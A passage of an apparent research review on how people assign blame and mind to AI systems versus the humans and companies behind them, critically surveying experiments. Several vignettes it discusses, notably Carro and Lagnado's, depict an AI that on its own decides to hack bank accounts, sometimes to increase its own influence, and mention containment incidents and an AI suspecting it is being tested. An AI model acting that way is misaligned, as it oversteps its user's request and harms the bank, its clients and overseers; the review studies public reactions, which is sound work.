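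An AI system's own claims seem to have little effect on how much mind people see in it. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a study in which an AI system told participants that it was sentient. Their average rating of its sentience rose only from 9.5 to 15.1, and most thought the feelings it expressed were pretended.

Most of these surveys ask about feelings, whereas the theories of blame depend more on agency. Few pollsters have asked whether people think chatbots have intentions. Rainie and Anderson found that 22% of users had felt manipulated while using one, but they may have felt manipulated by the company that designed it. In a poll from around the end of May 2026, three-quarters of Americans considered AI incapable of ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). If they meant that AI can't understand right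 and wrong, under the Path Model they should not blame it for anything, but they may have meant only that it would decide badly.

### What these ratings measure

The share of people who see a mind in AI depends heavily on the question. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans, and two-thirds thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness (University of Waterloo, *Is AI conscious?*, 2024). That is about four times the Sentience Institute's 17%. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is almost certainly unconscious but might be slightly aware could choose "some degree" in the first survey, answer "not sure" in the second, as 38% of the representative panel did in 2024, and give Dreksler and colleagues a probability of 5%.

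Answers to questions about the future vary just as much. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the researcher Lucius Caviola said that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. But in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public gave a 60% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2100. The two figures are unlikely to describe the same settled opinion. Many people have probably never thought about the matter and work out an answer from the wording of the question. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically studied what people have in mind when they say a chatbot is conscious. They may firmly believe it, be guessing or be speaking figuratively.

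Numerical scales have a similar problem. Ladak and colleagues labelled the ends of theirs "Not at all" and "A great deal", so participants had to decide for themselves what "a great deal" of self-control meant for an insect. They gave ants more agency than chickens, possibly because the description of ants mentioned building nests and defending the colony, while the description of chickens began with laying eggs. The descriptions of the machines could have had the same effect. Participants read that Cicero could "use deceptive strategies" and that the Tesla drove "with human supervision". Cicero's score of 39 is therefore partly a reaction to the two sentences participants read about it.

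People may also picture different things when they read "AI". The Sentience Institute has kept its wording the same since 2021 to compare results across years, but people reading "robots/AIs" may have thought of a film android then and a customer-service chatbot now. They could attribute less feeling to AI simply because they are picturing a different machine.

Participants in both Ladak and colleagues' study and the Corion study came from Prolific, so their average scores for perceived mind and threat are probably somewhat lower than the general public's. This matters less for the effects of describing Corion in different ways, because participants were randomly assigned to the versions.

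People gave nearly all of these ratings when nothing had gone wrong, so the ratings may be a poor guide to what the same people will think after an accident. The office manager who gave the assistant 60 for planning might give it 90 after it deletes the archive, having decided that it had a hidden aim. A colleague might give it 10 because deleting the archive made no sense.

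## Experiments that make the machine seem more or less like an agent

To test whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people blame it, researchers randomly assign participants to read different versions of an accident story that vary only in how the machine comes across. In most of these experiments, participants blamed the machine somewhat more when it seemed more like an agent. The results on blame for the people and companies behind the machine are much less consistent.

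### More apparent agency, more blame for the machine

Calling a machine an "autonomous robot" can lead people to attribute more agency and blame to it. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, wrote 24 short accident stories and called the device involved either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one story, the robot or machine was moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impaled a worker in the shoulder. The stories gave no information about what the machine had chosen or intended. Each of the 145 participants read eight stories, four with each label. On seven-point scales, they rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. A second experiment with 143 people produced nearly the same differences (0.30 and 0.35).

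These effects are small, but so was the change in wording. A bigger problem is that one of the three blame questions asked whether the machine "caused this accident to happen", so part of the difference may reflect judgments about causation rather than blame. Participants also rated the machine's agency after reading about the accident, so blaming the machine may have led them to see it as more of an agent.

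Dawtry and Callan's third experiment avoids both problems. They told 282 people about an armed military robot with either advanced or basic abilities, and asked about its agency before revealing that it had fired during a raid and killed a girl. The blame questions no longer mentioned causation. Participants rated the advanced robot higher on agency (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations). However, human oversight also differed between the two versions, so participants may have been reacting to the robot's autonomy as well as its intelligence.

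Kneer and Stuart tried to find out which abilities make people start blaming a machine. In their story, a robot called Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company. It uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% chance of polluting the local groundwater. The 347 American participants read about one of three robots:

- The basic robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar", but none for pollution or human health.
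- The middle robot had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking.
- The most sophisticated robot also had something like emotions. For example, it learned "distress" by associating it with a low battery.

Participants blamed the basic robot much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. The robot's abilities accounted for about 13% of the variation in blame, a much larger effect than Dawtry and Callan's label had. Yet participants thought all three robots were about equally wrong to use the fertiliser. People can apparently condemn what a machine did without blaming the machine for it.

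Details can make a machine seem more like an agent even when they have nothing to do with the harm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) adapted a real case from 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center received early doses of a COVID-19 vaccine and the hospital's leaders blamed an algorithm. Some participants read that the order of vaccination had been decided by an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about a nameless AI. A second story concerned an AI that censored important news.

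The humanlike descriptions raised blame on the AI by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, even though nothing in Tay's biography suggests that the AI is better at distributing vaccines. They also raised perceived mind from 2.31 to 3.03, which is below the middle of the scale. Participants liked, trusted and feared the humanlike AI as much as the nameless one, so a change in general attitude is unlikely to explain the result. The sample was small, with 163 people giving 216 judgements, because a technical fault showed many participants only one of the two stories.

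### When blame has to add up to 100%

How researchers ask the question seems to affect whether this extra blame on the AI reduces blame on others. In the experiment with Tay, Joo had participants rate blame separately for the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. Blame on the other three did not change significantly, and if anything tended to rise along with blame on the AI.

In the next experiment, Joo asked 101 people to read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old girl and divide 100% of the responsibility among five parties. Some participants read that the AI was called Tony, played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. They gave Tony a share 0.35 standard deviations larger than other participants gave a nameless AI, and gave the company a share 0.34 standard deviations smaller. The shares of the programmer and the team managing the AI did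 not differ significantly. Similarly, in an earlier survey of 180 people, in which Joo did not vary the description, each extra point of perceived mind was associated with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company.

Joo suggests that companies could use a humanlike AI as a scapegoat. But a company's share of the blame can fall even if nobody blames the company less. Suppose four people hear about the office assistant that deleted the client's archive, and each rates how much three parties are to blame, from 0 to 10. The last column of this invented example shows the result of converting their ratings to shares.

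| The person's view | Assistant | Office manager | Developer | Total | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is a tool | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| The assistant is an agent, which changes nothing about the others | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 36% |
| The assistant is an agent, and the developer should have controlled it | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| The assistant is an agent, so the developer is less to blame | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 25% |

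The developer's share of the blame is lower in all three of the "agent" rows, but only the last person moved any blame away from the developer. The third person blames the developer more than the first does, but gives it a smaller share. If a study reports only shares, readers can't tell these people apart.

Separate ratings have weaknesses too. Someone who has already given a company the maximum rating can't raise it further. People may also rate each party without asking who was more to blame. Joo suspects that separate ratings made it harder for participants to distinguish the parties' roles, and notes that an earlier study found a similar discrepancy between the two formats. Shares are better for dividing something limited, such as money that several defendants owe, but separate ratings are better for finding out whether people excuse a company because its AI seems like an agent.

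Joo's result for shares is also statistically weak. Both effects were significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A standard two-tailed test would give p-values of about 0.09 for both, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-tailed test is especially lenient for the effect on the company, since Joo had not predicted which of the human parties would benefit.

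Dawtry and Callan used separate ratings and found no transfer of blame. A manager responsible for workers' safety received almost the same blame whether the story involved a robot or a machine, a difference of 0.03 points. In the military story, the commanding officer's blame rating was 5.02 when the robot was advanced and 5.03 when it was basic. The ratings for the robot's technical operator were 4.73 and 4.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these people received much more blame than the machines.

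Kneer and Stuart's experiment is a possible exception. They state in the abstract that blame shifts from the human user to a more sophisticated AI system. Participants did rate the farming company as less reckless and its conduct as less wrong when it used one of the more sophisticated robots, but the drop in blame narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). They also judged different acts, the robot's use of the fertiliser and the company's decision to let the robot manage the fields. Putting a robot with no concept of pollution in charge of a farm is a worse decision than choosing one that understands what pollution does to people. Participants may therefore have blamed the company less because it chose a better robot, rather than because they shifted blame to the robot.

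### Planning or feeling

Most of these descriptions made the machine seem better at planning and more capable of feeling, so they can't show which matters. In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) varied whether a machine had meant to do harm, then looked at how participants' ratings of its mind related to blame. They concluded that the machine's perceived experience, or apparent ability to feel, mattered more than its apparent ability to plan.

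In the first experiment, 276 Americans read about a factory robot called George that crushed a worker called Lucy to death. In one version, George had learned that he could work faster without Lucy, and he hit her intentionally. In another, he malfunctioned and failed to recognise her. A third version gave no cause. Participants blamed the intentional George more than the accidental one (4.35 against 2.93 out of 7, or 0.65 standard deviations). They gave the company about 5.5 and the developers about 6 in every version. People who blamed George more did not blame the company or the developers less, so there was again no sign that blame had shifted from them to the robot.

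Participants also attributed more agency and experience to George when the harm was intentional. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement. Perceived experience explained part of the extra blame, but perceived agency did not. A second experiment with 186 participants, in which George only cut Lucy's finger, had the same result. This time, participants also blamed the company and the developers more when the injury was intentional.

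There are several reasons to doubt that feelings were really what mattered:

- The fatal story about the intentional George ended by noting that it was unclear whether he felt remorse, which invited participants to think about his feelings. The accidental version had no such line.
- The agency questions covered remembering, recognising people, reasoning and communicating, but not planning or self-control. All participants had already read that George could learn and recognise faces.
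- The experience questions asked about consciousness and personality as well as emotions. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, consciousness was almost as closely related to agency as to experience.

In Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's third experiment, the victim was a company. Participants again blamed the AI more when the harm was intentional, but they did not attribute more of a mind to it. Intention can therefore increase blame without first making the machine seem more humanlike.

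Other studies disagree about whether perceived experience, the capacity to feel, affects how much people blame a machine. In Joo's survey, perceived experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility more strongly than perceived agency did. Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed robots more than machines while attributing almost no capacity to feel to either. Kneer and Stuart found that having something like emotions made no difference once a robot understood pollution and human health. None of these results supports the prediction from moral typecasting that people will blame a machine less if they think it can suffer.

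Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied agency and experience independently in *Why people judge humans differently from machines* to separate their effects. They introduced 625 British participants to Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines with high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional nine of Alice's actions were, including digging through an unmarked grave, plagiarising song lyrics and giving women smaller pay rises.

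Zhang and colleagues used these answers to estimate how harm (H) and intention (I) combine to make an action seem wrong (W), each measured from 0 to 1. Their formulas can be applied to two extreme cases, a severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) and severe harm done on purpose (H = 1, I = 1).

| Alice | Estimated formula | Severe accident | Severe intentional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI | 0.37 | 0.96 |
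| Machine with high agency | W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Machine with low agency | W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I | 0.58 | 0.80 |

People judged the low-agency machine mainly by the harm it did. When the machine, Alice, had high agency, people gave her more credit for not intending accidental harm and criticized her more for intentional harm, much as they would a human. Averaged over all combinations of harm and intention, the gap between judgments of Alice the machine and Alice the human was 0.030 with high agency and 0.068 with low agency. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) reports something similar about judgments of humans. People held them either fully responsible for a wrong or not culpable because it seemed a mistake.

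Experience had no consistent effect on how much harm mattered. The estimated effect was positive in one analysis and negative in another, so the study doesn't prove that experience is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues also didn't ask about blame, which matters because Kneer and Stuart's participants judged wrongness and blame differently. Still, the result suggests that seeing an AI as an agent could sometimes lead people to judge it less harshly. An observer who thinks the office assistant made an honest mistake may be more forgiving than one who sees only a machine that destroyed an archive.

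### The same act by a person, a company or a robot

Researchers can also study perceived agency by keeping the act the same and changing who commits it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used an earlier version of the fertiliser story with 513 Americans. In this version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser polluted groundwater, and people in the area either fell ill or did not.

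In the published results, participants considered the act equally wrong whoever did it, but blamed the robot somewhat less than the person or the company. This difference was significant in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome, the exception being when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution and nobody fell ill. The difference was small, with the type of culprit accounting for about 4% of the variation in blame, compared with 22% for whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. The paper's abstract describes judgements of blame as relatively similar for all three. Kneer and Stuart's study of the three robots, which cited this paper while it was still a manuscript, lists it among studies in which people blamed AI more than humans, which is the opposite of the published finding.

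The experiment can't show whether blame moved from the robot to the farming company, because participants answered questions only about Jarvis.

Participants attributed similar knowledge to the robot, the person and the company. To test whether they meant this literally, Stuart and Kneer asked how far they agreed that Jarvis "knew", knew only in quotation marks, "had information" or "was aware". Participants did not prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, which Stuart and Kneer take as evidence that people really attribute mental states to robots. But half the participants had just read that Jarvis knew, so their agreement may have shown only that they remembered the story. Participants also responded the same way about the company, though many of them presumably doubt that a company is literally aware of anything.

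To the researchers' surprise, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. If so, less blame would shift from companies to their machines after severe incidents. But the evidence is weak (p = 0.047 when the robot knew, and not significant when it didn't), and the outcome did not significantly affect blame on the robot in Kneer and Stuart's other fertiliser experiment. By contrast, in a study of self-driving cars by Hong, which Stuart and Kneer also cite, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the harm.

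People's judgements of real failures are similarly mixed. In 2018, Shank and DeSanti presented people with seven real cases, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose almost only women with lighter skin. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, people were generally comfortable calling the AI's action wrong, but fewer than half thought that a moral violation had occurred. Those who thought an AI had more of a mind also saw its action as more intentional and more wrong. Joo points out that Shank and DeSanti measured perceived mind without varying it, so they couldn't show that it caused people to blame the AI.

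Adding information about how an algorithm worked also increased both perceived mind and blame. This doesn't fit well with the theory that people see minds in machines they can't otherwise explain. One possible reason is that describing an algorithm makes it sound sophisticated without making it much easier to understand.

### Agentive wording and "Dr. AI"

The experiments described so far gave readers different information about the culprit or its intentions, but a change in grammar alone might be enough to shift blame. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, people assigned a woman more blame and a larger bill when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether such wording also affects how people judge AI.

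One experiment used two accounts of Dr. AI, a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. AI "tried" to give accurate advice from what it "knew", then "made an error". In the other version, the company had designed Dr. AI to give advice from the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. AI. 122 American students each read one version, then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

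The averages were almost identical:

| Responsible party | Agentive wording | Instrumental wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor found effects only when their statistical model included students' self-reported familiarity with AI. Agentive wording led students with little familiarity to hold the AI more responsible, but not the other students (p = 0.032). It also led students to hold the company less responsible, especially those more familiar with AI. Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording makes everyone hold the company less responsible.

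That conclusion is too strong. The company's average rating was slightly higher with agentive wording. In a model where the effect of wording depends on familiarity, the "main" effect of wording usually applies only to people at one level of familiarity. "More familiar" is also relative, since half the students rated their experience of AI at 10 out of 100 or less. And the two versions differ in more than grammar. The instrumental one mentions the company's role more often, so readers who held the company more responsible after that version might have been responding to the extra mentions.

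It is unclear whether anthropomorphism explains the effect. Petersen and Almor used a questionnaire to measure the students' general tendency to see human qualities in non-human things, but the scores didn't help predict how much responsibility students assigned to either the AI or the company. They still think anthropomorphism is involved, because the wording had less effect on how students who knew more about AI judged it, and such people should have less need to think of it as a person. But the students never rated Dr. AI's mind, so the experiment didn't directly measure whether agentive wording made it seem more humanlike. Students who know more about AI may also differ in other ways, such as in their attitudes towards technology companies.

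The distribution of the ratings may matter more than the averages. The three most common ratings of the AI's responsibility were 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 49 obscures a disagreement between students who thought the AI bore no responsibility and students who thought it was fully responsible. Stuart and Kneer mention a similar division in work by Malle's group, in which about 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. A small rise in an average could mean that everyone blames the machine slightly more, or that a few people have started to think it can be blamed at all.

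### Applying the results to today's AI agents

The table compares the experiments that measured blame or responsibility for both a machine and the people or companies behind it.

| Experiment | What changed in the story | Machine | People and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawtry and Callan, industrial and other accidents | "Machine" became "autonomous robot" | More blame | No change for the manager |
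| Dawtry and Callan, military raid | The robot had more advanced abilities | More blame | No change for the officer or operator |
| Kneer and Stuart | The robot understood pollution and people | Much more blame | Slightly less for the company, not significant |
| Joo, separate ratings | The AI had a human biography | More blame | No significant change |
| Joo, shares of 100% | The AI had a name, a hobby and intentions | Larger share | Smaller share for the company |
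| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, fatal injury | The robot meant to do it | More blame | No change for the company or developers |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, minor injury | The robot meant to do it | More blame | More for both |
| Petersen and Almor | The AI became the grammatical agent | More responsibility among students unfamiliar with AI | Averages nearly equal, but less for the company in the statistical model |

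The results in the machine column are fairly consistent, although most effects are modest. Those in the other column fit the Path Model better than the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to divide, because most people who blame a machine more seem to blame humans as much as before. The findings are more mixed on whether perceived feelings matter and whether worse harm increases or reduces blame on a machine.

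Most of these stories predate today's AI agents. Joo collected all the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the other stories involve robots in factories, on farms or at war. Readers now have their own experience of AI, so a single label or a fictional hobby may influence them less. But real agents also do far more than the software people knew in 2022, and Kneer and Stuart's results suggest that substantial differences in ability affect blame more than labels do. The direction of the effects is therefore more likely to hold today than their size.

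A more basic difference is that a story can state what a machine knew or intended. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants read that George hit Lucy "intentionally", and half of Stuart and Kneer's read that Jarvis knew about the pollution. After a real incident, people have to work this out from logs, company statements and news reports, and experts may disagree. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people conclude once they accept that a machine acted knowingly than of what would persuade them that it did. They also used invented companies or gave readers little reason to care about the companies, so they largely leave out the distrust of a real company that, on Alicke's theory, would keep the blame on it.

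## Experiments that vary who decided what

In the experiments described so far, researchers varied how clever, human or malicious a machine seemed. Carro and Lagnado kept the machine's hacking skills the same and varied which decisions it made. Their story is the closest experimental match to a containment incident, because in five of its ten versions an AI system commits a crime nobody asked for.

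In the story, a general-purpose AI used by millions of people hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The user in this case is Henry Brown. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the losses, was to blame for them and could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

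### An innocent request

In the first of five studies, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI considered various options and decided by itself that hacking bank accounts was best. Participants rated the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and had been better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

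This study alone can't show why, because the AI acted last, broke the law and meant to do so, while Brown did none of these things. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations concerned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% wrongdoing.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

The second study tested the effect of autonomy. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

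- Brown told the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank. He chose both the goal and the means.
- Brown asked only for money. He chose the goal and the AI chose the means.
- Brown mentioned that he hoped to raise money for a political campaign. The AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and decided to hack the bank. It chose both the goal and the means.

| What the AI chose | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Foresight: AI | Foresight: user |
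|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 | 52 | 81 |
| The means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 | 69 | 42 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 | 69 | 41 |

Letting the AI choose the means raised its blame rating by more than 25 points and lowered Brown's by 37. Also letting it choose the goal changed each rating by less than one point.

Participants blamed Brown less when he asked for money than when he ordered the hack, because only ordering the hack makes him a criminal. The rise in the AI's blame is more informative, because the AI robs the same bank either way. Participants were probably reacting to whether it followed an order or made its own decision. The culpable control model would predict this, since an AI under orders seems less free to act otherwise.

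Carro and Lagnado expected blame to rise with each extra decision the AI made, but their results look more like a threshold. Once an AI chooses a harmful method by itself, people see it as autonomous enough to blame, and further independence adds little. If so, the public's blame after a real incident may depend more on whether anybody told the AI to do the harmful thing than on whether it had its own goal. People might still be more afraid of an AI with its own goals, but the study didn't measure fear.

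Participants may have cared about who introduced the crime rather than about autonomy as such. To test this, researchers could have Brown tell the AI to rob the bank but leave the method to the AI, so that he chooses the criminal goal and the AI chooses the means. If autonomy matters most, the AI's blame should stay near 74, but if people blame whoever had the criminal idea, it should fall towards 47.

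Even in the version where the AI chose its own goal, Brown told it that he wanted money. Participants blamed him as much as if he had asked for it, so they may have taken his remark as a request. With just over 50 people in each group, the results are compatible with a real difference of up to about 11 points, in either direction, in how much participants blamed the AI.

### The same part played by a person

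In the third study, 160 people read versions in which Brown and the AI swapped roles. Either a "rogue" AI told Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, or it told him to make money and he decided on his own to hack. Together, the second and third studies give the average blame assigned to a person and to an AI for doing the same thing.

| Part in the story | Blame on a person | Blame on an AI |
|---|---|---|
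| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out a hack on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decided alone to hack the bank, and did it | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the person more than the AI in every case, by between 20 points, when the hacker made the decision alone, and 40, when the hacker was obeying orders. People seem to expect a person to refuse a criminal order, but are less sure that an AI can. Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision, but the difference was much smaller. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) found that when both parties are human, people usually see the one who carries out an act as more of a cause than the one who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado found that when a human gives orders to an AI, people see the human as more of a cause.

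In the swapped story, the AI wants money to run its own political campaign. Participants who found that absurd might have given the AI low ratings for everything, which could explain some of the difference.

### Adding a developer

In the fourth study, 159 people also judged the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in safety tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and Brown had left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

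| Party | Blame, hack ordered | Foresight, hack ordered | Blame, only money requested | Foresight, only money requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 71 | 36 | 25 |
| AI | 49 | 53 | 68 | 61 |
| Developer | 78 | 81 | 82 | 62 |

When the AI chose the means, participants blamed it heavily but blamed the developer even more. Their blame ratings for the three parties totaled 187, while the ratings for Brown and the AI in the second study totaled about 124. This supports the Path Model's assumption that the total amount of blame is not fixed.

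Participants also blamed the developer about equally for ignoring test results and for not testing properly, although they thought a developer who had the results was better able to foresee the harm. A company apparently avoids little public blame by not looking for problems. But the two versions also differ in how guilty Brown is, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

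The developer's presence seemed to reduce the user's blame more than the AI's. When Brown asked only for money, his blame rating was 36, compared with 50 in the second study, even though he had now also neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's rating fell only from 74 to 68, which was not significant. When Brown ordered the hack, neither rating changed much. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party changes only how people judge other humans.

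The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The drop in Brown's blame was barely significant (p = 0.044), and it was not significantly larger than the drop in the AI's blame. Everyone in the second study also read that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. The first and fourth studies left this out, so the first may be a better comparison for the fourth. Between those two studies, Brown's blame fell by about 9 points and the AI's by about 10. When the developer is negligent, people may therefore blame everyone else slightly less.

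Carro and Lagnado also argue that their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap. The results show that people are willing to hold a developer responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But Matthias asked whether it is fair to blame the developer when nobody could have predicted the machine's behaviour. The developer in their study had ignored a warning or neglected its tests, so it deserves blame on almost any view. A harder test would involve a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

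### Splitting the AI into two parts

AI agents usually combine a language model, which interprets instructions and makes plans, with software that lets it act. In the fifth study, 160 people read a scenario that described these parts separately. The language model worked out how to carry out Brown's instruction, and an "agentic tool" then collected customers' credentials and transferred the money.

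When Brown asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. The tool, which carried out the hack, received somewhat more blame than the language model, which planned it (p = 0.039). If people simply blamed whoever chose the means, the language model should have received the most. Being closest to the harm seems to matter too, at least between two machines, though participants also read that the tool acted "autonomously". When Brown ordered the hack, he received 93 and the two machines received 50 and 48.

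Brown's blame score of 28 is his lowest in any version. It is well below the 50 he received in the second study and the 45 in the first, so the missing political campaign can't easily explain it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over more parties when they read about the AI's parts, even if nobody asks them to divide it. Or the longer technical description may have drawn attention away from Brown.

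Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI into two parts lowered its rating as a cause from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone. The two parts average about 74, so the real drop was probably smaller.

All five studies used small online samples of native English speakers from the UK and US and recorded what people said about an invented case rather than what they would do after a real one. Participants in the last three studies were about eight years older on average than those in the first two, which makes comparisons between studies less reliable.

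Like several of the earlier stories, this one also makes the AI's intention clear, for example by stating that it "decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that intentions can be less clear, since a user might order a hack as part of a security test, and an AI might suspect it is being tested. Brown is also an ordinary customer, whereas OpenAI both developed and ran the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

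### When nobody knows who decided

Sometimes the public learns that a person and an AI worked together on something that went wrong, but not which of them made the mistake. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people then assign more responsibility to the person than they would if the person had worked with another human.

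In their four experiments, 1,801 participants considered a bank team that assessed loan applications. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against customers or falsifying their financial information. One team member was always a human, either the participant or another employee. The other was a human colleague or an AI. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, and the table gives the first human's share out of 100.

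| Experiment | Whose share | With a human colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant's | 41 | 48 |
| 2, serious harm | Another employee's | 51 | About 65 |
| 2, minor filing error | Another employee's | 54 | 65 |
| 3 | The participant's | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | The participant's | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | Another employee's | 55 | 64 |

The increase was between 7 and about 14 points. It appeared even when participants were dividing responsibility between themselves and the AI and could easily have blamed the AI.

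The slider measures shares of responsibility, so it can't show that the AI increased human responsibility, as Nyilasy and colleagues describe it. The employee's share would also rise if people blamed the employee equally in both cases but blamed an AI less than a human colleague. The role-swap study makes this plausible, since its participants blamed an AI less than a person for the same behaviour.

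The experiments also tested whether autonomy or perceived mind explains the effect. In the second, participants judged which team member had more freedom to make decisions. They gave the human about 53 out of 100 when the other member was a human colleague and 71 when it was an AI. A mediation analysis attributed about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the human's share of responsibility to this difference. In the fourth experiment, participants saw much less mind in the AI than in a human colleague (3.6 against about 4.8 out of 7), but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people hold the human responsible because the AI seems constrained by its role, not because it seems mindless.

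That would be good evidence that autonomy matters apart from perceived mind, but the way the two were measured favours autonomy. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility with the same kind of slider, dividing each between the same two team members. They rated mind on a different scale, and only for the colleague or AI. The four questions about mind also mixed planning and memory with empathy and knowing right from wrong. No experiment measured both autonomy and mind, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses.

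The loan results are consistent with the bank robbery results. Carro and Lagnado stated that the AI had made the decision, and participants blamed it more than the user. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't say who had made the decision, and participants seem to have assumed that a human was in charge. In the office story, colleagues who hear only that the manager and the assistant cleared the drive together would probably suspect the manager.

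### Why the driving studies seem to disagree

Two sets of experiments on car crashes appear to contradict each other. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) found that people blame the machine less than the human. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blame the machine more.

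Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame when a car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors and can take over. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed the driver who had made the mistake. In the first experiment, with 786 people, making the mistake raised a driver's ratings by about 64 points out of 100, while being human rather than a machine made a difference of only about 2 points.

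In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both were at fault, and participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine, mostly because a human's presence lowered the machine's rating. In the second experiment, they rated the machine 76 when it drove alone, 59 when it failed in the same way while a human was supposed to be monitoring it, and 49 when it was the backup to a human driver.

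In Franklin and colleagues' experiments, each story had only one driver, and each participant read only about humans or only about machines, so no one was choosing between a person and a machine in the same car. Across two experiments, with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed machines somewhat more than humans for the same mistakes. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones.

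Both findings can be true. A machine may look worse than a human when people judge each alone, but when a human shares the controls, they have someone else to hold responsible. People may also have blamed the lone machine partly because they had no way to blame its maker. Franklin and colleagues couldn't explain the extra blame. Participants expected more mistakes from the machine, so the blame didn't come from disappointment in a driver they had thought superior. They may hold machines to a higher standard.

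Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no difference in how people blamed humans and machines. People blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This fits the results for the crashes in which only one driver made a mistake, but not the role-swap study, where people blamed a human more than an AI for the same crime.

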